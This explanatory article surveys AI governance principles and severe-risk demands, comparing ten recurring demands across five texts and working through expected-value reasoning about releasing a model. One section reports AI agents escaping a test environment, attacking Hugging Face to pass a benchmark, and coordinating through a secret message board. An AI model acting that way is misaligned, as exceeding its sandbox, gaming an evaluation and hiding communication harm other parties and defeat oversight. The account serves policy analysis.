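# Principles for governing advanced AI risk, and how national political traditions shape them

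## What is a set of AI governance principles, and who publishes them?

A set of AI governance principles is a short published list of general commitments or demands about how people should develop, use or govern artificial intelligence (AI). Most sets state aims, such as fairness, safety or human oversight, without specifying procedures for achieving them. Examples include the 23 principles that came out of a 2017 conference of AI researchers and Norway's Ten AI Commandments, which follow the pattern of the country's 1971 oil principles.

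There are many sets of AI governance principles. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) puts the number of AI governance initiatives worldwide at 2,220 as of November 2025, though that count covers more than lists of principles.

### How principles differ from laws, standards, policies and strategies

Four other kinds of document deal with the same subject and work differently:

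- A law creates duties that courts and regulators can enforce. Under the European Union's AI Act, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), a publication of the UN's telecommunications agency, high-risk AI systems must have risk assessment, detailed documentation and human oversight.
- A technical standard gives enough detail for an engineer to build to it or an auditor to check against it. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard of 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems.
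- A company safety policy is a developer's own account of how it tests its models and what it will do about dangerous results. Ministers told the UK Parliament that they had encouraged leading developers to publish such policies before an international summit in November 2023.
- A national strategy is a plan for what a country will fund and build. Canada's strategy of 2017 paid for research institutes and academic posts.

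Principles are a form of soft law, meaning published rules or promises that no court or regulator can enforce as such. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a body of 38 mostly wealthy democracies whose Council can adopt either a Decision, which binds every member that does not abstain, or a Recommendation, which is not legally binding. A Recommendation still carries "a political commitment" and an expectation that governments will do their best to implement it. The members chose this weaker form for AI in the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

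### Why authors choose principles, and what they give up

Speed is one reason. An OECD committee agreed in May 2018 to convene a group of experts, which met four times, and ministers adopted the text in May 2019. UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific organisation, has far more members and took two years. By comparison, the EU's AI Act took more than three years from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024.

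General wording also lets people who would disagree over the details sign the same text. The organisers of the 2017 conference, held at Asilomar in California, kept a point only if 90 percent of the scientists there agreed with it, according to New Atlas' *Move over Asimov* (2017). Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* (2021) reported that all 193 UNESCO member states adopted its text. But only 102 of them took part in the negotiating sessions, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), and the United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, attended as a non-member.

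Principles are also meant to last. The OECD wanted a text "flexible enough to stand the test of time". UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adopted in November 2021, does not give a single definition of AI, on the ground that any definition would have to change with the technology. The OECD did define AI, and its Council revised the definition in November 2023, partly to make clear that it covered systems that generate text, images and other content. Ministers revised the principles themselves in May 2024. All five remained, some with longer headings, so the general ideas seem to have lasted better than the wording.

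The principles lose precision as a result. Under the OECD's safety principle, AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety and/or security risks", but the text gives no test for what counts as unreasonable. It also repeatedly uses qualifiers such as "as appropriate". UNESCO's members conceded that their principles can conflict (transparency with privacy or security, for instance) and left the balance to "a contextual assessment" in each case. Both documents offer considerations for a developer deciding whether to release a particular model, but neither provides an answer.

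These principles also lack enforcement. UNESCO's member states apply their text "on a voluntary basis". The newest major text, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which the leaders of Finland and Norway launched in September 2026, has the same limit. It creates no agency or compulsory testing regime and sets no technical threshold for intervention, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

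Some specialists think there are already enough of these lists. Camelli and de Mooij wanted governments to negotiate a single framework with detailed annexes "rather than adding another declaration of principles". Norway funded their paper, and eight months later Norway's prime minister helped launch a new declaration, though its demands included an international institution.

### Who publishes them, and with what authority

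States have the most power to act on the principles they sign because they can turn them into law, though a joint declaration does not oblige them to. The main early example on advanced AI is the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the European Union agreed at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The United States and China both joined, which is rare for a text on this subject, and the wording left each country free to differ "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". No Nordic country was listed in its own name.

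Intergovernmental bodies also provide an institution that continues to operate after governments adopt the principles. The OECD's principles have 47 adhering governments by the ITU's count, nine of which are not OECD members. These governments face mild but recurring pressure, because an OECD committee has to report on how they are carrying out the principles and the OECD runs a public database where anyone can compare national AI policies.

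Membership also matters because it gives publishers competing claims to authority, based on either expertise or inclusion. Camelli and de Mooij argue that the OECD and the G7, the group of large industrial democracies behind the Hiroshima principles of October 2023, can move faster on technical standards, while only the UN can bring every state into the discussion.

A company directly controls its own products, so its principles can take effect the day its managers adopt them, but those managers can also withdraw them. In 2018, Google published AI principles that listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons. It dropped that list in 2025.

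Expert groups have no power of their own, so their influence depends largely on who asked for their advice. The European Commission appointed a group that in 2019 published guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The Commission has since said that those requirements guided its legislative work, which is a lot of influence for a voluntary text. Professional societies also write principles, but their authority is mainly over their own members. Roger Clarke, a scholar of information systems, gathered 30 early sets of principles from all these kinds of bodies. They overlapped so much that he could merge them into a list of 50 principles. He then scored 22 of the documents by how many of the 50 each reflected.

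Campaigners rely on signatures. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including senior staff of major AI developers, signed a call for international "red lines", according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). A long list of names can show politicians that a worry is respectable, but the signatories may not agree on a remedy.

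The categories of publisher overlap. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, coordinated the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which researchers developed at its conference and 5,720 people have signed.

### From fairness and privacy to severe risk

| Date | Text | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | Future of Life Institute |
| April 2019 | Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI | Expert group of the European Commission |
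| May 2019, revised November 2023 and May 2024 | Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence | OECD |
| November 2021 | Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence | UNESCO |
| March 2023 | Pause Giant AI Experiments | Future of Life Institute |
| May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | Center for AI Safety |
| October 2023 | Hiroshima Process guiding principles | G7 |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the European Union |
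| September 2025 | Call for AI red lines | Scientists, politicians and AI company staff |
| 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Future of Life Institute |
| September 2026 | A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Leaders of Finland and Norway |

The first intergovernmental sets were mostly about how people are affected when software helps decide who gets a job or a benefit, and whether anyone can find out the reasons for those decisions. The OECD's members grouped "fairness and privacy" with human rights and made "transparency and explainability" a separate principle. UNESCO's ten principles include "fairness and non-discrimination" and "right to privacy, and data protection".

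The remedies addressed those worries. Under the OECD text, people harmed by an AI system should get enough information to challenge its output. Under UNESCO's, they should be able to put their case to a named member of staff who has the power to correct the decision. UNESCO's members also ruled out using AI for social scoring (rating citizens by their behaviour) and mass surveillance, and wrote that, as a rule, people should not hand life-and-death decisions over to AI systems. UNESCO's ten principles do not mention catastrophe.

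The Asilomar list, which researchers drew up earlier, in 2017, has two clauses on privacy and two on transparency. Under a heading about longer-term issues, it also calls for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks" in proportion to their expected impact, and for strict controls on AI systems that improve or copy themselves. The OECD and UNESCO later took up concerns such as privacy and transparency but largely left out the longer-term ones.

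Governments first addressed severe AI risk in a major declaration at Bletchley in 2023. The text from the UK government's summit still mentions fairness, privacy and transparency, but it mainly concerns what the signatories called the "frontier" of AI. Three terms from that discussion appear in most of the later texts.

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that can write, program, analyse and do many other tasks at or near the highest level of capability that exists at the time. A frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one by 2026, so any rule about "frontier" models covers a changing set of products.

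Severe risk is the possibility of very large or irreversible harm. One example is someone using AI to help make a biological weapon. The governments at Bletchley wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and distinguished deliberate misuse from "unintended issues of control".

Loss of control is the extreme form of the second problem, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Even a system without hostile intentions could cause it by pursuing an ordinary task in ways its operators never approved, faster than they notice.

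Some of this entered the OECD's older principles in 2024, when its ministers added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down AI systems that risk "undue harm" or behave in undesired ways. The wording is much milder than the Bletchley Declaration's, and the clause covers any AI system, from a faulty recruitment tool to a frontier model.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

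Until 2026, politicians discussing loss of control over AI had to rely largely on hypotheticals. In July of that year, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a multi-step task without a person approving each step. OpenAI (2026) published a notice about the incident on 21 July.

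The agents were working on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Fortune (2026) reported later that month that they went into Hugging Face's datasets for material that would help them pass. OpenAI said they had acted without malice and only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, likewise found that the agent he studied was somewhat cautiously mapping out what it could do and was not trying to break things.

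Two longer reports followed a month later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a 37-page technical report from OpenAI and a 91-page report from two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which covers how the agents coordinated the attack through a secret message board. The two organisations' independence was limited, because OpenAI had commissioned their analysis and restricted it to the events of 7 to 13 July.

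That restriction matters because the behaviour began in May, more than two months before the break-in, according to CyberScoop's report on OpenAI's findings. In the meantime, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company concluded that the failure was as much one of alignment (getting a system to act as its makers intend) as of security.

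This was a small case by the definitions above, because the agents did no catastrophic harm and people could investigate afterwards and tighten the safeguards. But the mechanism operated outside a laboratory, at a company with more resources to prevent it than almost any other. The case is also fairly strong evidence for the narrow claim that a developer's own tests can become a source of danger.

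Political leaders drew on it quickly. On 16 September the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Five days later President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched their Call at the UN in New York. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) refers in its opening to AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards". The two leaders cited the Hugging Face attack to argue for urgency, according to the Romanian outlet DCNews, relaying Politico. The UN's scientific panel on AI released a brief on the loss of human control the same day, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

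## What do the principle sets aimed at severe risk ask for?

Ten demands recur in the texts on severe AI risk: human control, testing before release, independent evaluation, incident reporting, security of model weights, capability thresholds, red lines, verification, an international institution, and control over the pace of development. Of five texts from the three years before the Finnish-Norwegian Call, none contains more than six of these demands, and two contain only one.

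### The five texts

The G7 governments addressed their Hiroshima guiding principles of October 2023 to organisations that develop advanced AI. The eleven principles apply in proportion to the risks:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development, both before and after release.
2. Find and fix vulnerabilities, incidents and patterns of misuse once a system is in use.
3. Publish what each system can and cannot do, and which uses suit it.
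4. Work towards sharing information and reporting incidents, including with governments and academics.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management.
6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders.
7. Help users recognise AI-generated content, for example through watermarks.
8. Give priority to research that reduces risks.
9. Give priority to AI for problems such as climate change, health and education.
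10. Help to develop international technical standards.
11. Manage the quality of training data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The governments weakened the last of these in the final version. The G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* called for controls and audits of training data, including data "which could result in harmful model capabilities", which might include research on how viruses become more infectious. The final version omits the audits and that phrase. A separate code of conduct adds recommended actions, and the OECD later built a voluntary reporting framework around it, according to ISED's *Toolkit for small- and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) deploying artificial intelligence (AI)*, a guide from Canada's industry ministry.

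In May 2024, 16 companies made promises in their own names at a summit in Seoul. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, and the UK government had added more names by February 2025. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) list eight things that each company will do:

1. Assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
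2. Set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduces them, and check whether a model has crossed one.
3. Explain which safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds.
4. Set out what happens when a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, the company will not develop or deploy the model at all.
5. Keep investing in its ability to do all this.
6. Assign responsibilities and enough resources to the work.
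7. Report publicly on progress, except where that would increase risk or reveal too much sensitive commercial information, and share the withheld detail with trusted parties such as its home government.
8. Explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks and the company's adherence to its own framework.

The companies also promised to follow current good practice, such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and protecting model weights. Each was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France.

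The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) is much shorter and is addressed to governments. Its signatories list dangers that include engineered pandemics, large-scale manipulation and mass unemployment, and warn that some AI systems have already behaved deceptively while their developers give them more autonomy. They ask for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" that builds on existing frameworks and corporate promises and holds every provider of advanced AI to "shared thresholds". They want it in operation, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed.

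The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other senior figures, convened the 16 signatories of *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (27 March 2026). The signatories include Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They want governments to regulate AI companies, and they reject the arguments that technology moves too fast for regulation, that companies will regulate themselves, and that geopolitical competition matters more than public safety. They name three urgent areas. On peace and security, they object that armed forces are putting commercial AI into weapons prematurely, and they warn of biological, chemical and nuclear risks. On the rule of law and human rights, they point to surveillance, discrimination and political misinformation. On the environment, they cite the electricity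 and water that data centres use. They also call for a more inclusive global dialogue and want "AI safety" to cover social, political and economic effects as well.

The last text is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published in July 2026. They write that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up development until nobody can understand or control the resulting systems. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time", they argue, but competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

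The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, but only a small minority of the labs' employees signed. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi relayed a rough count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies.

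### The ten demands

None of these five texts explicitly calls for human control of AI. The red lines signatories warn that it will become difficult "to exert meaningful human control", and the AI company employees raise a similar concern, but neither group turns this into a demand. The closest is an item on the red lines campaign's list of possible prohibitions, which covers weapons that kill "without meaningful human control and clear human accountability". That prohibition would bind armed forces but not most AI developers. For AI systems in general, the OECD's override and shutdown clause is more explicit than anything in these texts.

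Developers would have to test what a model can do before releasing it to customers. The companies at Seoul promised to assess risks "before deploying that model or system", but they did not say which dangers they would test for, or how thoroughly. ISED reported that small businesses that use AI told a G7 workshop that the corresponding Hiroshima principle was among the hardest to apply. This is a reason to place the duty on the company that builds the model.

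Under independent evaluation, outsiders would do some of that testing instead of the developer. The G7 calls for "diverse internal and independent external testing measures". A developer would have to let outsiders examine the model, and someone would have to pay skilled people to do it.

Incident reporting would oblige a developer to tell others when something goes wrong. The G7 asked organisations to "work towards" the "reporting of incidents", and to share information on dangerous capabilities, whether or not the developer intended them. The governments set no deadline and did not say how serious an incident must be to require a report. The Seoul commitments cover information sharing but do not mention incidents, which looks like a large gap after the Hugging Face attack. In September 2026, Amodei asked the UN Security Council for international mechanisms for reporting serious safety incidents,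 according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission and try to remove its safeguards, so a theft can undo the developer's other precautions. The companies at Seoul promised "to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights" through cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders. The promise covers only unreleased weights, so a company is still free to publish its weights for anyone to download.

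A capability threshold is a stated level of model ability at which extra duties begin. Under the Seoul commitments, each company must "set out thresholds at which severe risks" would be intolerable, give examples, and explain how it chose them. It may define them by a model's abilities, estimates of risk, or the safeguards in place. The company sets the levels itself, after taking advice from trusted parties such as its home government "as appropriate", and can change its approach later if it explains why. Twenty-seven countries agreed at the same summit to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Shared thresholds would stop a company from changing its own threshold when a model gets close to it.

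Red lines are mainly a demand on states, which would have to agree on "specific prohibitions on AI uses or behaviors" and then enforce them. The campaign gives examples, including AI control of nuclear launches, mass surveillance, and the uncontrolled release of AI agents that could attack critical infrastructure. But it does not endorse any of them, and the call itself contains none, as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* pointed out. Segerie, a lead organiser, replied to a critic online that the breadth was intentional, because the exact wording "must emerge from a dedicated negotiation". Treaties do come about that way, but the breadth makes the call hard to argue with, since supporters can each imagine different lines. In 2024, a group of scientists that included senior Chinese researchers had been more precise, calling for a ban on AI systems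 that copy themselves, seek power, carry out cyberattacks on their own or hide their abilities during tests.

The campaigners also argue that red lines are feasible because they are the minimum that rival states can agree on. The record is mixed. The United States and China have agreed to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions. But countries meeting in Geneva in November 2026 agreed only to two more years of talks on autonomous weapons, with no binding limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States.

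Verification means that outsiders check whether a company or state does what it has promised. The red lines signatories use the word "verifiable" to ask for this, and the campaign's organisers want independent audits, according to the Ukrainian outlet Mezha's *Експерти закликали світові уряди визначити "червоні лінії" для використання штучного інтелекту*. Inspectors would need access to records, and perhaps to data centres, which companies and governments are reluctant to grant. The companies at Seoul promised only to explain how outsiders are involved in checking them, so a company could keep that promise by reporting that no outsiders are involved.

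An international institution would need money and powers from the states that set it up. The Elders' signatories come closest to asking for one when they write that the UN "has an essential role", but they don't specify the role. The red lines organisers wanted a new body to supervise the agreement, though again the call itself doesn't ask for this. The United States is the main obstacle. At the Security Council in September 2026, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios opposed a global regulator and wanted cooperation to focus on sharing best practices, Hürriyet Daily News reported. Two months later, with weeks left before the red lines deadline, the UN Secretary-General asked countries to develop a global framework within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

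Control over the pace of development is the newest of the ten. The employees want "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", but they do not say what those tools are. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that they do not call for a stop or a pause. Jason Wolfe, a signatory at OpenAI, suggested starting with more openness about training runs and companies' internal use of new models, then adding a way for countries to verify each other's restraint.

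People who take the same risk seriously disagree about whether this is enough. Zvi supported the letter because governments cannot improvise such tools in a crisis, and because people can agree to prepare for a slowdown without agreeing that it is time for one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, called the letter "softpedaling". He objected that security measures and stronger oversight, two of the employees' reasons for wanting more time, would be useless against an AI system that kept improving itself. Zvi replied that the letter needed vaguer language to get so many signatures.

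Others have made firmer demands. In a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lawmakers who led the drafting of three American state laws on frontier AI asked AI companies to set up a pacing framework immediately. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing AI far beyond human ability, to last until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in".

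### Which texts contain which demands

| Demand | Hiroshima principles (2023) | Seoul commitments (2024) | Red lines call (2025) | Elders' declaration (2026) | Pacing the Frontier (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Testing before release | Required | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Independent evaluation | Required | Recommended | Absent | Absent | Absent |
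| Incident reporting | Recommended | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Security of model weights | Recommended | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Capability thresholds | Absent | Required | Recommended | Absent | Absent |
| Red lines | Recommended | Absent | Required | Absent | Absent |
| Verification | Recommended | Recommended | Required | Absent | Absent |
| International institution | Absent | Absent | Absent | Recommended | Absent |
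| Control over pace | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Required |

The coding rule is as follows:

- "Required" means that the authors command, promise or directly request the thing, with no wording that lets the addressee skip it. It describes the wording only, since none of the five texts is legally binding.
- "Recommended" means that they name the thing but soften it with words such as "should", "may", "as appropriate" or "work towards", or leave open what anyone has to do.
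- "Absent" means that they do not ask for it. A warning about a problem does not count as a demand.
- Only the texts themselves count. Example red lines on the campaign's website and comments by individual signatories do not.

A reader could dispute several marks. The G7 put the words "commensurate to the risks" before all eleven principles, so a stricter coder would downgrade both "required" marks in the G7 column. The verification mark in that column is based on the draft's preamble, where the governments promised to propose monitoring tools. Red lines are marked "recommended" because of a general statement that organisations "should not" build or deploy AI in ways that, for example, facilitate terrorism.

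In the Seoul column, the companies' promise not to deploy a model beyond their own thresholds is listed under thresholds, not red lines, because it names no prohibited use or behaviour, though the red lines campaigners cite it as support for their idea. Under pace, "required" refers to the tools for slowing down, which are all the employees request.

The differences in the table mostly depend on whom each set addresses. The G7 and the companies wrote rules for developers, which cover testing and security. The other three groups wrote to governments and left out such details. The Elders' main demand, that governments regulate companies, is not one of the ten items in the table, so their nearly empty column does not mean their text is the mildest.

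### What "independent evaluation" leaves undecided

Independent evaluation has wide support, but the commitment is less specific than it sounds. The G7 asked for "independent external testing". The companies at Seoul promised external red-teaming without qualification, but said only that their risk assessments "should" consider results from "independent third-party evaluators" and governments, as appropriate. Anyone applying either version would have to settle four questions.

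First, neither text specifies who chooses the evaluator, so the developer can choose it, pay it and set the terms. An evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. The developer can also narrow what the evaluator examines, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack.

How much access evaluators should get is also unsettled. An evaluator who gets only the public version of a model tests the model and its safeguards together, which reveals little about what a thief could do with the weights. To learn that, the evaluator needs a version without the safeguards, and perhaps the records of earlier tests. Developers have a legitimate worry about sharing these, because they would have to protect every extra copy.

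The timing of tests may matter most. The G7 wanted testing before and throughout "deployment and placement on the market", and the companies promised assessment before deployment, but neither group defined deployment, so a company could use a model internally for months, including to build the next model, and bring in outside testers just before the public launch. *Pacing the Frontier* raises concerns about this kind of internal use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test at the time.

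It is also unclear what should follow a bad result. Under the Hiroshima principles, the developer should apply "appropriate mitigation". Under the Seoul commitments, it compares the risk with thresholds it set itself. In either case, the evaluator cannot delay a release, and the developer does not have to publish the findings in full. In a statement on red lines from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a group of scientists proposed a stricter rule. It puts the onus on developers "to convincingly demonstrate that red lines will not be crossed", so a missing or unclear result would count against release.

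Two companies could therefore keep a promise of independent evaluation in very different ways. One might hire a consultancy for a week, give it the public chat version of a model the company's staff have already used for months, read the report and launch on schedule. The other might give a government institute a version of its model without safeguards during training, then delay the launch by two months because of the findings.

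## How do principle sets weigh benefits against severe or unprecedented risks?

Principle sets handle conflicts between the benefits of AI and its severe risks in five ways. They may list both side by side, call for precautions in proportion to the risk, impose duties above a capability threshold, set red lines, or limit the pace of development. Only a red line, or a threshold that carries a ban, settles whether a developer may release a particular model.

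### Five ways of balancing

A minister may have to decide whether to let a developer release a model that could speed up the search for new medicines but might also help someone design a virus.

The Finnish-Norwegian Call names benefits and risks together but gives no rule for choosing between them. AI "has potential to improve lives, advance science and strengthen our economies", according to the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland, but frontier models pose "serious risks to safety and security if not appropriately managed". The leaders ask for testing but not for a pause, and they do not say what to do when a test shows that a model is both very useful and somewhat dangerous.

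The G7 governments wanted developers to apply the Hiroshima principles in a way "commensurate to the risks", so the minister should demand more precautions here than for a translation tool. She still doesn't know how many precautions are enough, or whether some risks are too large to accept at all. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, which compares AI with older safety-critical industries, describes a stricter version of this rule in British nuclear regulation. Operators must keep reducing a risk until any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. The operator makes that case in writing, and the regulator judges it plant by plant. Proportion can therefore work as a rule, but only if someone has the power to reject the operator's case.

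Under a capability threshold, the rules for a model depend on whether it falls above or below a set line. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, proposes binding international duties "applying only to systems above a compute-and-capability threshold". To cross it, a model would need roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ computing operations in training and demonstrated abilities well beyond those of earlier models. Below it, each country would make its own rules. The idea comes from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on shared standards only for banks whose failure would endanger the global system.

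Computing operations are easy to count, but they are becoming a worse guide to what a model can do, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same computing power. Stauffacher therefore wants regular reviews. What happens when a model reaches a threshold also matters. Under the Finnish-Norwegian Call, states would hold a meeting. Behrens and Özcan compared company policies from late 2024 on a model that could help someone with basic scientific training make a pathogen. Anthropic promised to stop developing such a model, while OpenAI promised only to stop deploying it.

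Red lines remove the weighing of benefits against risks. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* defines them as prohibitions on things "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". If releasing the model would cross a line, the minister refuses, however many diseases it might help to cure. This works well for uses that a government can simply decide against, such as letting an AI system make nuclear launch decisions. It works less well for what a model might do after release, because no test can show that a model has zero chance of helping someone design a virus. Somebody still has to decide how small a chance is acceptable. One of the campaign's sample red lines already contains a threshold, since it would cover mass manipulation by systems whose powers of persuasion "demonstrably exceed human expert levels".

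The last approach is to limit the pace of AI development. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," Amodei of Anthropic wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He does not want companies to stop training models. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he believes an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. Slowing the pace would not settle the minister's decision about the current model, but it would give her more time to study it before the next one arrives.

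A limit on pace delays the benefits of AI but does not rule them out. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, acknowledges that the delay still does real harm. It is also unclear when the slowdown should end. The state lawmakers whose letter appears on the New York State Assembly's website want companies to coordinate until progress on safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capability, but there is no common unit for measuring the two.

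A limit on pace also needs more cooperation than the other approaches. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the AI companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by continuing, whatever its rivals do, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. By contrast, a company can keep to its own threshold alone, though at some disadvantage.

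### Expected value, maximin and precaution

Economists and philosophers have more exact rules for decisions like the minister's.

To find the expected value of an option, the minister multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. She then chooses the option with the highest total. Under this rule, a small chance of an enormous loss can outweigh a large chance of a modest gain. The researchers at Asilomar came close to this rule when they asked for planning against catastrophic risks in proportion to their expected impact. The rule is difficult to apply because the minister needs a probability for each outcome.

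Under maximin, a decision-maker compares the worst outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This is attractive when nobody can estimate the odds. But someone who followed the rule consistently would never fly on holiday, because the worst outcome of flying is death, which is far worse than being bored at home. The rule ignores how unlikely a crash is and how good the holiday would be.

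Under the precautionary principle, lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. Governments adopted the best-known version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which concerns the environment. That version applies to threats of serious or irreversible damage and requires only cost-effective measures, so governments can still weigh costs. Stronger versions require developers to prove that a product is safe before selling it. The IDAIS scientists proposed a rule of this kind for red lines.

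People estimate the probability of familiar risks by counting past cases. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year from how many burned down in previous years. Nobody can do this for a catastrophe caused by a frontier AI model, because there hasn't been one.

A clean record shows that a risk is very small only if the record is very long. A rule of thumb in statistics is that if something has not happened in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident only that its probability per trial is below about 3/n. Showing in this way that the chance of catastrophe is below 0.1% per release would take about 3,000 releases without one, and showing that it is below 0.01% would take about 30,000. The releases would also have to be comparable, but each generation of frontier models can do things the previous one could not, so years of safe chatbots are little evidence of whether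 the first model that can run a laboratory will be safe.

Experts therefore have to base their estimates on theories about how a disaster might unfold, comparisons with other technologies, and near misses. No one can tell from the Hugging Face attack, for example, how often an escape from a test environment would lead to something much worse. Reasonable experts can reach very different estimates, and they have no past results to show whose method is better.

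### A worked example

The following example is invented, and its units are arbitrary. Releasing a model brings a benefit of 100 or, with probability p, a catastrophe that costs 100,000. Holding the model back brings 0. The expected value of release is:

100 × (1 − p) − 100,000 × p

This is above zero only if p is below about 0.1%, or one in a thousand.

Suppose that experts' estimates of p run from 0.01% to 1%. Release is then worth about +90 by the lowest estimate and −901 by the highest. The experts disagree only about p, but that disagreement is enough to reverse the decision.

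The minister might average the two estimates, but the pessimist's would largely determine the result. If she gives the pessimist only a one-in-ten chance of being right and otherwise trusts the optimist, her p is about 0.11% and release is worth about −9. Under maximin she would hold the model back at any p above zero.

Now add a test that costs 10. The developer releases the model only if it passes.

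| Policy | Value if p = 0.01% | Value if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the model back | 0 | 0 |
| Release without a test | +90 | −901 |
| Test that stops 99% of catastrophes, no false alarms | +90 | +79 |
| Test that stops 90% of catastrophes, no false alarms | +89 | −11 |
| Test that stops 99% of catastrophes but rejects 20% of safe models | +70 | +59 |

At p = 1%, the expected benefit from safe models is 99. Subtracting 10 for the expected harm from catastrophes the test misses (1% of 1% of 100,000) and another 10 for the test itself gives the +79.

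With the 99% test, the two experts can agree on what to do without agreeing about p. The optimist gives up only about 0.1 by testing first, and the pessimist changes from opposing release to supporting it. This is a strong argument for mandatory testing because it doesn't require resolving the disagreement about p, which nobody knows how to do.

But it fails with the 90% test. When a model passes, the pessimist's estimate falls from 1% to about 0.1%, which is the break-even point. Release is then worth roughly nothing, and the developer has spent 10 on the test. At p = 1%, a test has to stop about 91% of catastrophes for the policy to be better than holding the model back. A minister who would otherwise hold a model back makes things worse if she releases it because it passed a weaker test. False alarms do less damage here than missed catastrophes. A test that wrongly rejects one safe model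 in five but stops 99% of catastrophes is much better than one that never rejects a safe model but stops only 90%.

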